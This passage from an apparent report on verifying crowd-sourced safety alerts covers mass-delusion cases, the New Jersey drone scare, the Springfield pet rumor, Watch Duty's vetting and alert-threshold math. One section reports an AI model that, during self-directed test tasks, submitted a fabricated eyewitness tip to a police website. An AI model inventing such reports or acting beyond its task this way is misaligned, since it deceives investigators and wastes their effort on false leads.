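In June, a chemist at the University of Washington reported that ordinary road damage could explain all the pits, which increased with a car's age and mileage, and could not substantiate any account of pits appearing within minutes or hours. Improbable Research's *History of mystery pits* (2008) adds that police found most of the pits on older cars, while new cars on dealers' lots had none. Bartholomew and Goode write in *Mass Delusions and Hysterias* (2000) that people had started looking at their windshields instead of through them.

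Scoring the callers' reliability would not have helped, because they described their windshields correctly. The police needed to know how many windshields had pits before anyone worried about them. An officer could have estimated this on the first evening by examining a few dozen cars whose owners had not complained. Nobody called on April 18, although the pits were all still there, so the number of calls had followed public attention rather than the amount of damage.

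A few of the reports may have been about real vandalism. A sergeant at the police crime laboratory attributed 5 percent to hooligans and 95 percent to public hysteria. Those figures were a rough estimate at best, but a wave of mistaken reports can easily contain some correct ones.

Bartholomew and Goode describe other scares in which expectation shaped the reports. In September 1944, a woman in Mattoon, Illinois, told police that a prowler had sprayed her and her daughter with gas. The local paper ran the headline "Anesthetic Prowler on Loose." Two more families then told police about similar attacks, which they said had happened just before hers. An AI system has to sort such reports by when the police received them. If it sorted them by the date of the supposed attack, it would wrongly conclude that the newspaper could not have influenced these families.

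In Taipei in 1956, at least 21 people reported that a stranger had slashed them with a razor or something like it. Police concluded that eight had cuts from other objects, seven had cut themselves, five had made innocent false reports and one had made up the story. One man gave a detailed account of an attacker with a mysterious black bag. After a doctor found that a blunt object had caused the wound, the man said he had assumed it was the slasher "because of all the talk going around." Another doctor called the police about what turned out to be an old wound that had reopened. So neither vivid detail nor an expert's opinion shows that a report is independent.

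### The New Jersey drones

The New Jersey drone scare began on November 18, 2024, with reports of drones near important sites. By December 3, so many people were calling 911 about drones that the FBI opened a separate tip line. An FBI official said on a press call published by The White House (2024) that the line had received about 5,000 tips by December 14. Investigators considered fewer than 100 of them worth pursuing.

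Two days later, four federal agencies gave the figures as more than 5,000 reported sightings and approximately 100 leads in a joint statement, reprinted by AAAE (2024), an association of airport executives. The often-repeated numbers are therefore accurate, but they are easy to misread. A lead is a tip that deserves more investigation, not a confirmed drone, and the other 98 percent of tips were not necessarily false. Later in the same call, the FBI official called all 5,000 "leads," so an AI summarizer working from the transcript could have reported fifty times too many.

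The FBI compared a map of the sightings with the approach paths to the Newark, Kennedy and LaGuardia airports, and the densest areas matched. This suggests that thousands of people were looking at the same ambiguous lights from landing planes. The officials did not mention correcting for where people live, which would have made the comparison stronger. Other evidence also supported this explanation. Very few of the reports came from pilots, and observers on the ground determined that every large fixed-wing "drone" was a crewed aircraft.

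People have mistaken stars for aircraft too. Maryland's former governor posted a video of lights he had watched for about 45 minutes, and viewers soon recognized the constellation Orion in it. In 1914, thousands of people in British South Africa took stars and planets for German warplanes, according to Bartholomew and Goode.

However, security personnel confirmed drone sightings at two military sites, Picatinny Arsenal and Naval Weapons Station Earle. A defense official said the military did not know who was flying the drones or why. A system that dismissed every drone report as part of the panic would have missed these sightings. They deserved more weight than others because trained observers made them at known locations, although those observers also relied on their eyes.

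The federal agencies said in a joint statement that they had found nothing "anomalous" (Murray, 2024). On January 28, 2025, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that the Federal Aviation Administration had authorized the drones for research and various other reasons. She added that many belonged to hobbyists and that curiosity had made the situation worse. Her explanation accounts for lawful drones, but she didn't say how many of the sightings were drones at all, so it is best read alongside the December findings about planes.

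### Moral panics and the Springfield rumor

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm about a group or threat, out of proportion to the evidence. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda's 1994 book on the subject gives five criteria, which Garland, in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, summarizes:

- Concern: some reported conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people treat those supposedly responsible as villains, or "folk devils."
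- Consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified.
- Disproportionality: people exaggerate how common the conduct is or how much harm it threatens.
- Volatility: the alarm appears suddenly and can fade as fast.

Seattle's drivers were worried, but most had nobody to hate. Bartholomew and Goode call that episode a collective delusion and reserve "moral panic" for cases like the Salem witch trials. The difference matters to a safety app because a false belief about a group of neighbors can put them in danger, while one about sand fleas harms few people.

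One such case occurred in September 2024 in Springfield, Ohio, where thousands of Haitian immigrants had settled. A resident posted in a local-crime Facebook group that Haitians had killed a cat. She had heard this from a neighbor and said the cat belonged to a friend of the neighbor's daughter. When the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard found the neighbor, the neighbor said the owner was an acquaintance of a friend and that she didn't know the owner herself, so the story was even further from a witness than the post had suggested.

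Someone put a screenshot of the post on X. Within days, Donald Trump told tens of millions of viewers of a presidential debate that immigrants in Springfield were eating people's pets. City officials said they had no credible reports of this. By then, people were circulating several other items as support:

| What people shared | What it was |
|---|---|
| Screenshots and reposts of the Facebook post | The same third-hand story |
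| A photo of a man carrying a goose | A picture taken in Columbus, not Springfield |
| The arrest of a woman accused of killing and eating a cat | A case in Canton, Ohio, and the woman was not Haitian |
| A Springfield resident's police report about a missing cat | The owner found the cat alive in her own basement |

The posts were hearsay, the photo and the arrest concerned other cities, and the police report was a mistake. An AI system that grouped these items by topic would have found four kinds of evidence, apparently from unrelated sources, which looks much stronger than a pile of identical reposts. Without the rumor, nobody would have connected a goose in Columbus with a cat in Springfield.

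The harm was real. Officials counted more than 30 bomb threats in Springfield, all of them hoaxes, and some schools had to evacuate.

The case fits most of the five criteria, but consensus is doubtful, since the city's police, its mayor and Ohio's Republican governor all contradicted the rumor. Slačálek argues in *Morální panika a její kritici* that scholars need to rethink the consensus criterion. He also objects to the disproportionality criterion, on the grounds that nobody can judge scientifically how much concern is appropriate. That objection is fair when people disagree about values, but it has less force when they disagree about a fact, such as whether anyone ate a cat.

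A summarizer can check for posts that blame a whole group and for reports that rise much faster than confirmed incidents, without having to diagnose a moral panic. When both happen at once, it should stop treating more posts as evidence and send the claim to a person. It should not announce that residents are panicking, because the scare may include a real incident, as the drone sightings at the military sites showed.

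### Whether the apps make people more afraid

If safety apps make their users more afraid, they may also produce some of the reports they collect, because frightened people notice more strangers and noises. The evidence that the apps increase fear is suggestive but weak.

The Nextdoor survey by Hopp and his colleagues found a link between use and worry but could not show which came first. Vo interviewed people who had recently started using neighborhood apps and found that the apps gave them useful news, such as reports of nearby fires, but also made them continuously anxious. In a 2023 study of Citizen in Atlanta, Ishita Chordia and colleagues combined interviews with observations and an analysis of the app's design, and concluded that the app heightened users' anxieties about safety. Interviews can show how an app might frighten someone, but not how many users it frightens or how worried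 they would have been without it.

In a randomized trial published in 2011 by Britain's National Policing Improvement Agency, Paul Quinton found that giving people information about local crime and policing did not increase their fear of crime. A randomized trial is better evidence of cause than a survey or interviews, but this one tested official information, such as crime maps, rather than phone alerts sent whenever somebody hears a bang. An alert app mostly shows the exceptions, while a map can also show that most streets are quiet.

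Vo similarly notes that readers can mistake repeated posts for a trend. In a sample of Neighbors posts from Brookhaven, Georgia, 54 percent raised concerns about suspicious behavior. Residents told Vo that the same handful of people often did much of the posting on local networks.

A company could test the effect by randomly assigning new users to receive every alert, only confirmed alerts or a weekly summary, then asking all of them about their fear of crime two months later. It should also count how many reports each group sends. If people who receive every alert report more strangers than people in the other groups who live on the same streets, the alerts are probably causing some of the reports.

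### One author, many reports

The Brookhaven user who wrote about the "suspicious character" at the door posted four times that day about the same visitor, according to Vo. The last two posts came a minute apart, with video. The user was annoyed, not trying to deceive anyone. But counting posts would give four suspicious incidents, and a weekly AI summary might describe them as a "series". Counting each account only once per incident solves this.

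One person who controls many accounts or devices can make a single report look like many. In 2016, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, showed that software could imitate many phones on the traffic app Waze and report congestion that didn't exist. They proposed that nearby phones confirm one another's presence. Fake devices could confirm each other, but few real drivers' phones would confirm them, so they would stand out as an isolated cluster.

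Even real devices don't prove that there are many people. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. The phones were real and their locations were correct, but they all moved together at the same speed. A safety app can also look for this sign of a single cause. Accounts that joined on the same day, always post within minutes of each other and never disagree deserve the same suspicion.

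AI has made it easy to write convincing reports, and one such report has already reached the police by accident. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," placed this person near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

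The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and nobody had told it to deceive the police. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such cases as having minimal real-world impact. The police website flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. Officials did not explain why, so it isn't clear whether the filter detected that the tip was fake or flagged it by chance.

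Anthropic found the tip on September 28, more than ten weeks after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable." A ten-week delay would be far too long for a safety app, since people act on an alert within minutes.

The tip referred to a description and a street already on the police page, and added only a claim to have seen someone. A real witness might write something equally vague, but a report that only repeats published details is very weak evidence, whoever wrote it. An app can check for this by removing every detail that was public when the report arrived and seeing what remains.

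Software that looks for identical wording will miss AI-written copies, because a model can produce twenty versions of one story in different styles. An app can instead limit the combined weight of reports from new accounts. If twenty accounts with no history all report a shooting within five minutes, the system should treat them as one unverified source until something connects them to different people at the scene. This will sometimes undervalue reports from real newcomers, who may have joined because something frightening happened. A matching report from an older account nearby or a separate 911 call can restore the weight of their reports.

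### Tracing and grouping reports

Many of these mistakes have the same remedy, which is to find out where each claim started before counting it. A system can do this in five steps:

1. Record when each report arrived, who sent it and how they know. The choices should include "I saw it," "I heard it," "someone told me" and "I read it."
2. Follow every repost, link and "my neighbor said" back to the earliest available source. If the trail ends at a friend of a friend, the claim remains hearsay no matter how many people share it.
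3. Group the reports that have the same origin. Matching text and images will reveal most simple copies.
4. Count each group once, using the likelihood ratio of the best-placed person in it.
5. If the remaining groups still share an ambiguous noise or a widely publicized fear, discount them with the effective-number formula.

Shared mistakes are especially helpful in the third step. Two witnesses may both write "Alder Street" because the event happened there, but if both write "Adler Street," one has probably copied the other, or both have copied a third person. Posts that share an unusual detail nobody else mentions can be linked in the same way, even after an AI model has reworded them.

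The system needs to label each report's event and origin separately. If two people independently see the same crash, their reports describe one event but have two origins, and merging them would discard good evidence. A reposted video of an old crash has the same origin as the original video, even if its new caption places the crash on another street.

In the Alder Street case, the third message belongs with the woman's post in one group, and the radio message belongs with the 911 call in another. Her neighbor's account of the man in the hoodie forms a third group. That leaves two reports of bangs, one secondhand report of a man running, and no report of anyone seeing a gun.

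This work should come before a language model weighs the reports, because repetition alone can sway a model, as Schuster and colleagues found.

### Surges after publicity

Publicity can multiply reports even when what people see hasn't changed. In a hypothetical town, 50 people a night notice aircraft lights that they can't identify. Normally one in 500 of them reports a drone, or about one report every ten nights. After a week of drone headlines, one in ten does, so the town gets five reports a night, fifty times as many as before, from the same number of sightings.

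A system should therefore record when a subject appeared in the news, in a viral post or in an official warning, and compare the reports from before and after. It should also check where the reports come from. If reports of a gas smell spread outward from one street, there may be a leak. If they start all over the city within an hour of a television story, the story is the more likely cause. In Seattle, the damage seemed to move toward the city, but newspaper coverage had started in the city weeks earlier.

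Reports that follow publicity can still be true. After a wildfire makes the news, for example, people who report smoke may be seeing a real fire. So the system should lower the likelihood ratio for reports made after publicity, preferably to a value measured during earlier surges, rather than ignore them. It can also look for evidence that attention alone can't produce, such as an injured person or a sensor reading like a radar detection of a reported drone.

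### The system's own alerts

An app that sends an alert may count the replies it prompts as confirmation. Suppose the Alder Street alert reaches 16,000 phones when the estimated chance of a shooting is 2.9 percent. One recipient in 2,000 replies with something like "I heard that too," which makes eight replies. If the system gives each reply a modest likelihood ratio of 2, the eight replies multiply the odds by 256 and raise the estimate to 88 percent. The system might then send a stronger alert to more people and get more replies.

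To prevent this, the app has to record who received each alert and when. A reply from a recipient should have a ratio of about 1 unless it adds something the person observed. "I heard it too" adds almost nothing, but a new photo of broken glass might help show whether there was a shooting.

Reports from people who received the alert still matter, because the people closest to an event are also the most likely to get the alert. The app can ask them an open question, such as "What did you see or hear?", without repeating the details it already has. It could also leave one detail out of the alert, as detectives withhold facts about a crime. If the first witness mentioned a white van and the alert did not, a recipient who independently describes a white van provides real support for the first report.

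The app's log doesn't record what happens to an alert after it leaves the app. Someone may copy it to Facebook, where a worried relative reads it and calls 911. The dispatcher then sends a car to check, the scanner software picks up the radio dispatch, and the claim returns to the app as police radio traffic. Something close to this happened in Orange, Massachusetts, when the neighboring town's police chief phoned about a shooting that existed only in an AI summary.

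The system can catch some of these loops by searching incoming reports for its own wording and mistakes. If its alert misspelled a street or turned a person's name into "shooter," and a later report contains the same error, the report probably came from the alert. Each alert could also carry a machine-readable code identifying the original report. Another app that receives both the original post and the alert could then count them as one claim. The code will be lost when someone retypes the alert or reads it aloud to a dispatcher, so call-takers also need to ask, "Did you see this yourself, or did you get it from an app?"

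## Checking a claim before publishing it

Tracing reports to their origins shows how many witnesses there are, but not whether they are right. On Alder Street, two people independently heard bangs, but their reports contain nothing that would distinguish gunfire from fireworks. To tell which it was, a system needs evidence from outside the reports. Some checks take software less than a second and others take a person several minutes, so it makes sense to run the fastest first.

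### Seven checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The times in this table are rough estimates for a service that already has the necessary data, not measurements.

| Check | What it can rule out | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | A dispatch from another county, an address that doesn't exist, a time-zone error | Under a second |
| Age of the material | An old post, or an old photo with a new caption | A few seconds |
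| Drill or exercise | Training traffic, a film shoot, a planned burn | Seconds with a calendar of events, minutes without one |
| Original audio or image | A misheard word, or a detail that the summary added | Seconds for software, one to three minutes for a person |
| A second source of a different kind | A hoax, or one person's mistake | Seconds to ten minutes |
| The responsible agency | An event that responders have already found to be false | Seconds for a public incident feed, minutes to hours for a reply |
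| A human reviewer | A joke, a contradiction, an accusation without evidence | Two to five minutes, if someone is on duty |

The checks on time and place, age, drills and the original recording can only show that an alert is wrong. A made-up report of a shooting at a real address, posted a minute ago, would pass all of them. Only a second source or the agency can confirm that the event happened.

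The system shouldn't always delete a claim that fails a check. If a dispatch comes from another county, the system should move it to that county's map and restart the checks, because people there may need the warning. If a video turns out to be two years old, the system should drop it but keep any separate report of the same event.

Finding an earlier copy of a photo proves that the photo is old, but failing to find one proves very little, because most neighbors' photos have never been online. Many apps also strip out the recorded date when someone shares a picture. Weather records can help, since a video of heavy rain can't be from this afternoon if the local weather station recorded no rain.

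Drills are easier to recognize if local agencies tell the service about them in advance. The service could list them on a calendar, along with film shoots, planned burns and fireworks displays. It should hold reports that match a listed event rather than delete them, because a firefighter can get hurt during an exercise. Crews often agree on a phrase such as "real-world emergency" for that situation, and software can search the transcript for it.

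The service can check the original audio with little effort by running it through a second speech-recognition program and comparing the two transcripts. A person needs to listen only if the transcripts differ on a word that changes the meaning, such as "no," "shot" or "weapon." The software should then compare the draft alert with the transcript and delete anything the transcript doesn't support.

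The best second source depends on the event. A hillside camera may show a wildfire, a river gauge can register a flood, and traffic data can show a slowdown within minutes of a crash on a main road. Shootings are harder to confirm because they leave little for an instrument to measure, though an ambulance sent to the reported location would be useful evidence. A lack of confirmation from a source counts against a claim only if that source would normally have picked up the event.

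Human reviewers are the scarcest resource for checking reports. CrimeRadar posted about 60 incidents around Longmont in a day. If each takes three minutes to review, that area needs three hours of work a day, and a thousand similar areas would need 375 eight-hour shifts. If software sends reviewers only one incident in 50, seven or eight shifts are enough. Human review is therefore feasible, but it depends heavily on the rule that selects the incidents.

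Reviewers should hear the recording before they read the AI's draft. Someone who has just read "shots fired" is more likely to hear it.

### How Watch Duty reports a wildfire

Watch Duty runs most of these checks before it notifies anyone. The nonprofit app tracks wildfires and, since June 2026, floods, and now has more than 20 million users. John Mills founded it in 2021 after a fire burned near his Northern California home and he received no official alert, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026).

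Members of the public can't put a fire on Watch Duty's map. Volunteers apply, go through a panel interview and a background check, and then receive training, according to its *Help Protect Communities*. Scanner experience helps but isn't required. Every reporter starts as a volunteer contributor, monitoring radio traffic and helping reporters verify information. Watch Duty had more than 450 staff and volunteers by August 2026, according to its *Five years later, we're still hoping you never need us* (2026).

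Watch Duty describes its process like this:

1. Software picks up a 911 dispatch or another early sign of danger and alerts the team.
2. Reporters who cover that region start following radio traffic, cameras, satellites and official announcements.
3. They assess the information and wait for responders at the scene to describe conditions.
4. If they see a potential threat to life or property, they notify the public.
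5. They keep posting updates until the threat is over.

At the start, the software only notifies a reporter. If it gets the words of a dispatch wrong, a volunteer loses a few minutes, but nobody gets a false alert.

Watch Duty's *Code of Conduct* says that "accuracy is more important than speed" and bans hearsay and speculation. Information must come from a source such as a radio transmission, a firefighter, a sheriff or the state fire agency, and figures for how much of a fire is contained must be official. Reporters discuss everything on an internal messaging system before publishing it. They never publish the names of patients or victims, license plates, or any address except the incident's. They name first responders only when quoting an official source.

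Photos from users add context to what reporters hear on the radio and see on cameras, Merritt of Watch Duty told Marketplace (*As LA blazes rage, even firefighters turn to Watch Duty*, 2025). But Watch Duty doesn't publish an incident based solely on an unverified post or a report from the public.

At Watch Duty, people do the publishing, except that official data feeds, such as the one from the National Interagency Fire Center, can create or update an incident automatically. Watch Duty adds a note to these incidents that no reporter is actively monitoring them. Automation is sensible here because the software only passes on what an agency has already recorded.

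The rules haven't made Watch Duty slow. In Government Technology's *Popular Wildfire App Highlights the Radio Encryption Dilemma*, Brian Fennessy, the fire chief of Orange County, California, says the app sometimes has information minutes after someone reports a fire. Fennessy works with Mills on publishing information, so he isn't a neutral judge. He also praises the app's speed and coverage, which are easier for a fire chief to notice than a low error rate.

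Watch Duty's methods would be harder to use in a crime app. A wildfire burns for hours in view of cameras, fire crews often talk about it on open radio, and a report about it rarely accuses anyone. Watch Duty also has fewer incidents to check. It tracked more than 12,000 fires in 2023, or about 33 a day across the ten states it covered around then. CrimeRadar posted nearly twice that many incidents in a day around one Colorado city. A crime app could be as careful as Watch Duty only by publishing much less. That might be an improvement, since many of CrimeRadar's alerts are about incidents as minor as nosebleeds.

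### Ring's cameras and Fire Watch

On January 6, 2026, Ring (2026) announced Fire Watch, a feature that connects its Neighbors service to the nonprofit Watch Duty, and gave Watch Duty $1 million. When Watch Duty identifies a wildfire, nearby Ring customers get an alert. If they have a paid Ring subscription, their outdoor cameras automatically start checking for smoke and flames and warn them of any they detect. Customers in the alert zone can also choose to send snapshots to Watch Duty. Amazon, Ring's parent company, planned to start the rollout that spring.

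The order of these steps prevents many false alarms. Suppose a city has 10,000 cameras, and each mistakes fog or barbecue smoke for a wildfire once every 1,000 hours. If all of them were always checking for smoke, they would produce ten false alarms an hour. If only the 200 cameras near a known fire are checking, they produce one every five hours, and their smoke warnings are far more likely to be true. However, the cameras can't discover a fire that Watch Duty hasn't found.

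Each detection goes only to the camera's owner, who can look out of the window to check it. The snapshots give Watch Duty a second kind of source. Under Watch Duty's own rules, someone should review them before other people see them, but Ring didn't explain in its announcement whether a reporter does.

### Crisis maps and newsrooms

After the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, volunteer crisis mappers put Haitians' calls for help on a public map using Ushahidi, an open-source platform. People texted a short phone number, Creole speakers abroad translated the messages, and volunteers worked out the locations. Ushahidi lets administrators mark reports as verified, but they can also publish unverified ones.

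That was a reasonable choice in Haiti, because the messages were meant for people who could help. A false plea might waste a rescuer's trip, while a delay could kill someone under a collapsed building. But most people who receive a neighborhood crime alert can't help anyone, and the alert may put a stranger at risk. So Haiti's map is a good model for passing urgent reports to responders, but not for sending accusations to residents.

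A language model could now do some of the sorting. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) uses more than 200,000 posts on X about six earthquakes. Its system gives a model each post and the US Geological Survey's estimate of the earthquake's impact at that location. The model rates the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The system then writes separate reports for different levels of plausibility and confidence, so that an unlikely but potentially important claim goes to a person for checking instead of being discarded.

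This is an easy way to add a second source, and a flood app could do the same with river gauges. But Douglas and colleagues tested whether the ratings varied and changed the resulting reports, not whether the ratings were correct. The official estimate is also fixed for each earthquake, and can miss one weak building on a street that otherwise escaped damage.

Journalists' rules are stricter because newsrooms publish to everyone. The European Journalism Centre's *Verification Handbook* (2022) is a guide for journalists and aid workers who use material from the public. An excerpt in GIJN's *A Guide to Verifying Digital Content in Emergencies* advises them to set up their procedures before a disaster and to verify both the source and the content. It also warns that they should never simply trust a source, whether a witness, a victim or an authority.

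In *Using Social Media as a Police Scanner*, a journalist describes following these principles during the 2013 shooting at Los Angeles airport. The journalist's team saw eyewitness reports online and contacted the city police, the local FBI office and the county coroner. They held back whatever they couldn't confirm, even when major news organizations were already reporting it, because those organizations often relied on unnamed police sources.

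News 5 Cleveland treats police and fire scanner traffic like a viewer's tip, which it verifies before reporting. Watch Duty accepts scanner traffic as a source and labels the resulting updates "per scanner traffic," but it also waits for word from the scene. A dispatcher who sends an engine to "smoke on the ridge" is repeating what a caller said, while a captain who radios "two acres, moving uphill" is looking at the fire. An AI system should record which kind of report it heard and treat only the captain's as confirmation.

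### What Nextdoor and CrimeRadar say they check

Firehouse reported that after police in Boulder and Longmont complained in late 2025, Nextdoor added extra verification for shootings and wildfires and a map where local agencies can correct alerts. The company hasn't explained what the verification involves. Checking when a post first appeared would have stopped the false shooting alert in Boulder, but only asking a second AI model whether the alert looked credible might not have.

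CrimeRadar told the Athol Daily News that it checks addresses, screens posts with additional AI systems, and sends sensitive incidents to a person. The company also said that when it removes an incident because of user complaints, it reviews the case to improve its audio processing. It may attach an agency's own report to a post, and staff will update or remove a post if an agency points out a discrepancy.

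Much of this checking happens after publication. Removal depends on somebody noticing the error and reporting it, and nobody did so in Orange, Massachusetts. Neither company mentions checking for training exercises, even though they are a known cause of false alerts.

The false report of a "shooter at Town Hall" in Orange also failed to trigger CrimeRadar's criteria for escalating high-stakes incidents. The company hasn't published those criteria, so outsiders can't tell why. They may depend on the category the software assigned. If the software filed the call as a routine request for a cruiser, a rule based on categories would not have escalated it, regardless of what was in the summary.

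A safer rule would be to search the finished text for words such as "shooter," "hostage" or "bomb" and send any match to a reviewer before publication. This works even when the software has transcribed the audio incorrectly, because the frightening word is in the draft. The check costs little to run, and the company can test it on its past mistakes.

According to Citizen's published criteria, moderators consider whether a user's video is newsworthy, clearly explains what is happening, could help someone and respects privacy. Those are good editorial criteria, but a clear and newsworthy video can still be misleading, so moderators should also ask where and when the user filmed it.

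### Language models as claim checkers

A service could also ask a language model with web access whether a claim is true. Researchers have published a lot about how models check old claims but little about new ones. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) notes that it didn't test the "breaking news problem". *RealFactBench* (2025) found that performance fell sharply on claims from after the models' training data ended. Web search should help with that, but only if somebody has already published the answer.

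Suzgun, Shen and colleagues ran the most relevant test in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories and put them to six chatbots with web search. The best four answered more than 90 percent correctly. Accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower in a one-day test without answer options. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

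More than 70 percent of the errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong source or no useful one. Complete search failures were especially common for very local details, such as an incident in a village. A claim about Alder Street is that kind of detail, and the BBC has no story ten minutes after the bangs. The search might find only the app's own alert, copied to Facebook, and the model could wrongly treat it as confirmation.

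The wording of a question also affects the accuracy of the answer. Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots about real events but changed one fact in each question. For example, one story described nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question applied those details to the six survivors. The accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time, and even Gemini 3 Pro, which was best at spotting such errors, accepted it 20 percent of the time. A service should therefore ask "What is happening at Town Hall?" rather than "Where did the Town Hall shooter go?"

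A checker also has to be able to report that there isn't enough evidence to judge a claim. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,392 claims about news from November 2025. Each claim came with only the evidence available three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. If human reviewers decided that this evidence was insufficient, the correct answer was "ambiguous."

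With only the early evidence, GPT-5.2 was right 81 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was right only 24 percent of the time, because it kept declaring claims true or false without good grounds. But 84 percent of the claims were ambiguous at that stage, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have beaten every model. Xu and colleagues also used a score that gives the three answers equal weight, and GPT-5.2 did best on it.

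Hardly any evidence exists in the first minutes after a neighbor's post, so a model checking the claim should usually answer "cannot tell yet." A model that often gives a definite verdict within a minute is probably guessing.

People on X already check claims by replying to a post and asking Grok whether it is true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches. A safety app should require a chatbot to give a link and the exact passage that supports its verdict, then use ordinary software to confirm that the passage is on the linked page.

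Among the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51 percent true. So people often doubt accurate posts, and a check is useful for confirming a claim as well as for rejecting one. X's Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts, can't confirm a post, because X's rules prevent notes that vouch for a post from appearing under it. Only 3 percent of the questioned posts had a visible note, and users who wrote notes typically did so half an hour after someone had asked Grok.

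Professional fact-checkers don't always agree with each other. Wack and Warren cite an earlier study in which they agreed on 59 percent of posts, while Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 58 percent. A service that sends its hardest cases to one reviewer should expect some wrong decisions and get a second opinion before it accuses anyone.

Models check claims better when evidence has had time to accumulate. The system in *Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026) looks for false claims in posts about a hurricane and wildfires, retrieves evidence on each claim, and then discards any claim that the evidence doesn't clearly disprove. Three people reviewed a random sample of 600 of the remaining claims and confirmed that nearly all were false. The sample doesn't measure how many false claims the system missed, but the second check against the evidence is worth copying because it lets the model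 withdraw a verdict it can't support.

### When officials are slow, silent or wrong

Confirmation from the responsible agency is usually the strongest evidence a service can get, but it may come too late. Some areas had little or no warning of the Eaton and Palisades fires, which killed 31 people in Los Angeles County in January 2025. Newsday attributes delays in official warnings to bureaucracy and the difficulty of making decisions under pressure. Pete Curran, a retired firefighter who works for Watch Duty, said its reporters can be faster partly because they aren't in charge of the incident. A service that always waited for an official warning would have alerted people in those parts of Los Angeles County late or not at all.

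Encryption can remove the radio as a source. Longmont encrypts its police radio but not its fire radio, so an app can receive only the fire crews' calls. The Orange County Fire Authority's radio is encrypted too, although its chief, Fennessy, wants it open. He told Government Technology that "nothing we say on our radio channels is secret," but that reversing the change is complicated and expensive. A service has to track which channels it can receive in each town, or it may treat silence on an encrypted channel as a sign that nothing is happening.

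Even when officials know what happened, they may not be free to say. Police Chief James Sullivan of Orange told the Athol Daily News that policy sometimes prevents him from sharing information he would like to release. Cindy Hunter, the dispatch supervisor in Greenfield, said dispatchers can't disclose certain details. The software should therefore record "We can't comment" as no answer, not as a denial.

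Officials can be wrong as well, especially early on. In 1954, police north of Seattle suspected vandals of causing the windshield damage, and *Using Social Media as a Police Scanner* cites the Boston Marathon bombing and the Newtown shooting as cases where unnamed police sources were unreliable. A service should note how an official knows something, just as it would for a neighbor, because an officer at the scene is a much better source than a spokesperson who has only read the post being checked.

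"No record of that" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it may mean that nothing happened, that nobody has called yet, or that another agency is handling the event. The reviewer should ask whether anyone has gone to look. In the Alder Street case, one call to the dispatcher after 10:05 would have revealed the firework tubes, which nobody had mentioned on the radio.

The service should call the police itself rather than leave that to its users. CrimeRadar advises people to verify its reports with the news media, the live audio or the authorities. If one in 500 of the 16,000 people who received the Alder Street alert called the police, and each call took two minutes, dispatchers would spend more than an hour answering the same question. A reviewer could instead make one two-minute call to a non-emergency line before the alert goes out.

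Nextdoor's map for agencies avoids phone calls, but a small department would have to watch the map day and night, along with any similar tools from other apps, to correct claims it didn't make. Police Chief Todd Dodge of Greenfield said his department already finds it difficult to monitor social media. Many alerts will therefore go unanswered, so a service shouldn't treat an alert as confirmed just because no agency has objected to it.

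## Deciding whom to alert, and when

After running its checks, a service often has only a probability that a claim is true. It therefore needs an amplification threshold, which is the probability a claim must reach before the service shows it to a given audience in a given form. The threshold should be much lower for warning people about a fire than for accusing someone of starting it, because a false accusation does much more harm than a false warning.

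### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that the event is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. An alert is a mistake only if nothing happened, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Silence is a mistake only if the event is real, so its expected cost is p × M. The service should send the alert when silence would cost more:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and dividing by F + M gives the threshold:

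p > F ÷ (F + M)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either. Statisticians use the same rule for any yes-or-no prediction. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of ways to make predicted probabilities accurate, gives an example in which a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, which makes the threshold 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent.

If missing a real shooting does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, then F = 1 and M = 9, and the threshold for sending an alert is 10 percent. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as leaving out a correct name, then F = 99 and M = 1, and the threshold for naming a suspect is 99 percent.

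In the gunshot example, the estimated chance that there had been a shooting was 2.9 percent after the first post, 23 percent after a witness reported seeing a gun, and 94 percent after responders confirmed the shooting. The first post alone doesn't justify an alert, but the witness's report and the responders' confirmation both do. Even 94 percent would be too low to justify naming the shooter, and the chance that a particular man fired the gun is lower than that.

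A builder who finds it hard to set F and M can start from the ratio of false alerts to real ones. If reports have a 2.9 percent chance of being true, about 33 alerts would be false for every real one, so sending them makes sense only if a miss is at least 33 times as bad as a false alarm. At 23 percent, the ratio is 3.3 to one. Residents may find it easier to say how many false alerts they would accept for each real one than to compare F and M.

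The formula works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove true. If only 3 percent of the claims that a system rates at 20 percent are real, all of them will clear a 10 percent threshold, although none should.

### Who can use the warning

The benefit of a warning also differs from one recipient to the next. Of the 16,000 users within a mile of the Alder Street laundromat, 1,000 live within a quarter of a mile. Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm to each user. A warning about a real shooting might do 9 units of good for someone nearby, who can stay away from the window, but only 0.5 for someone farther away, who was never in danger.

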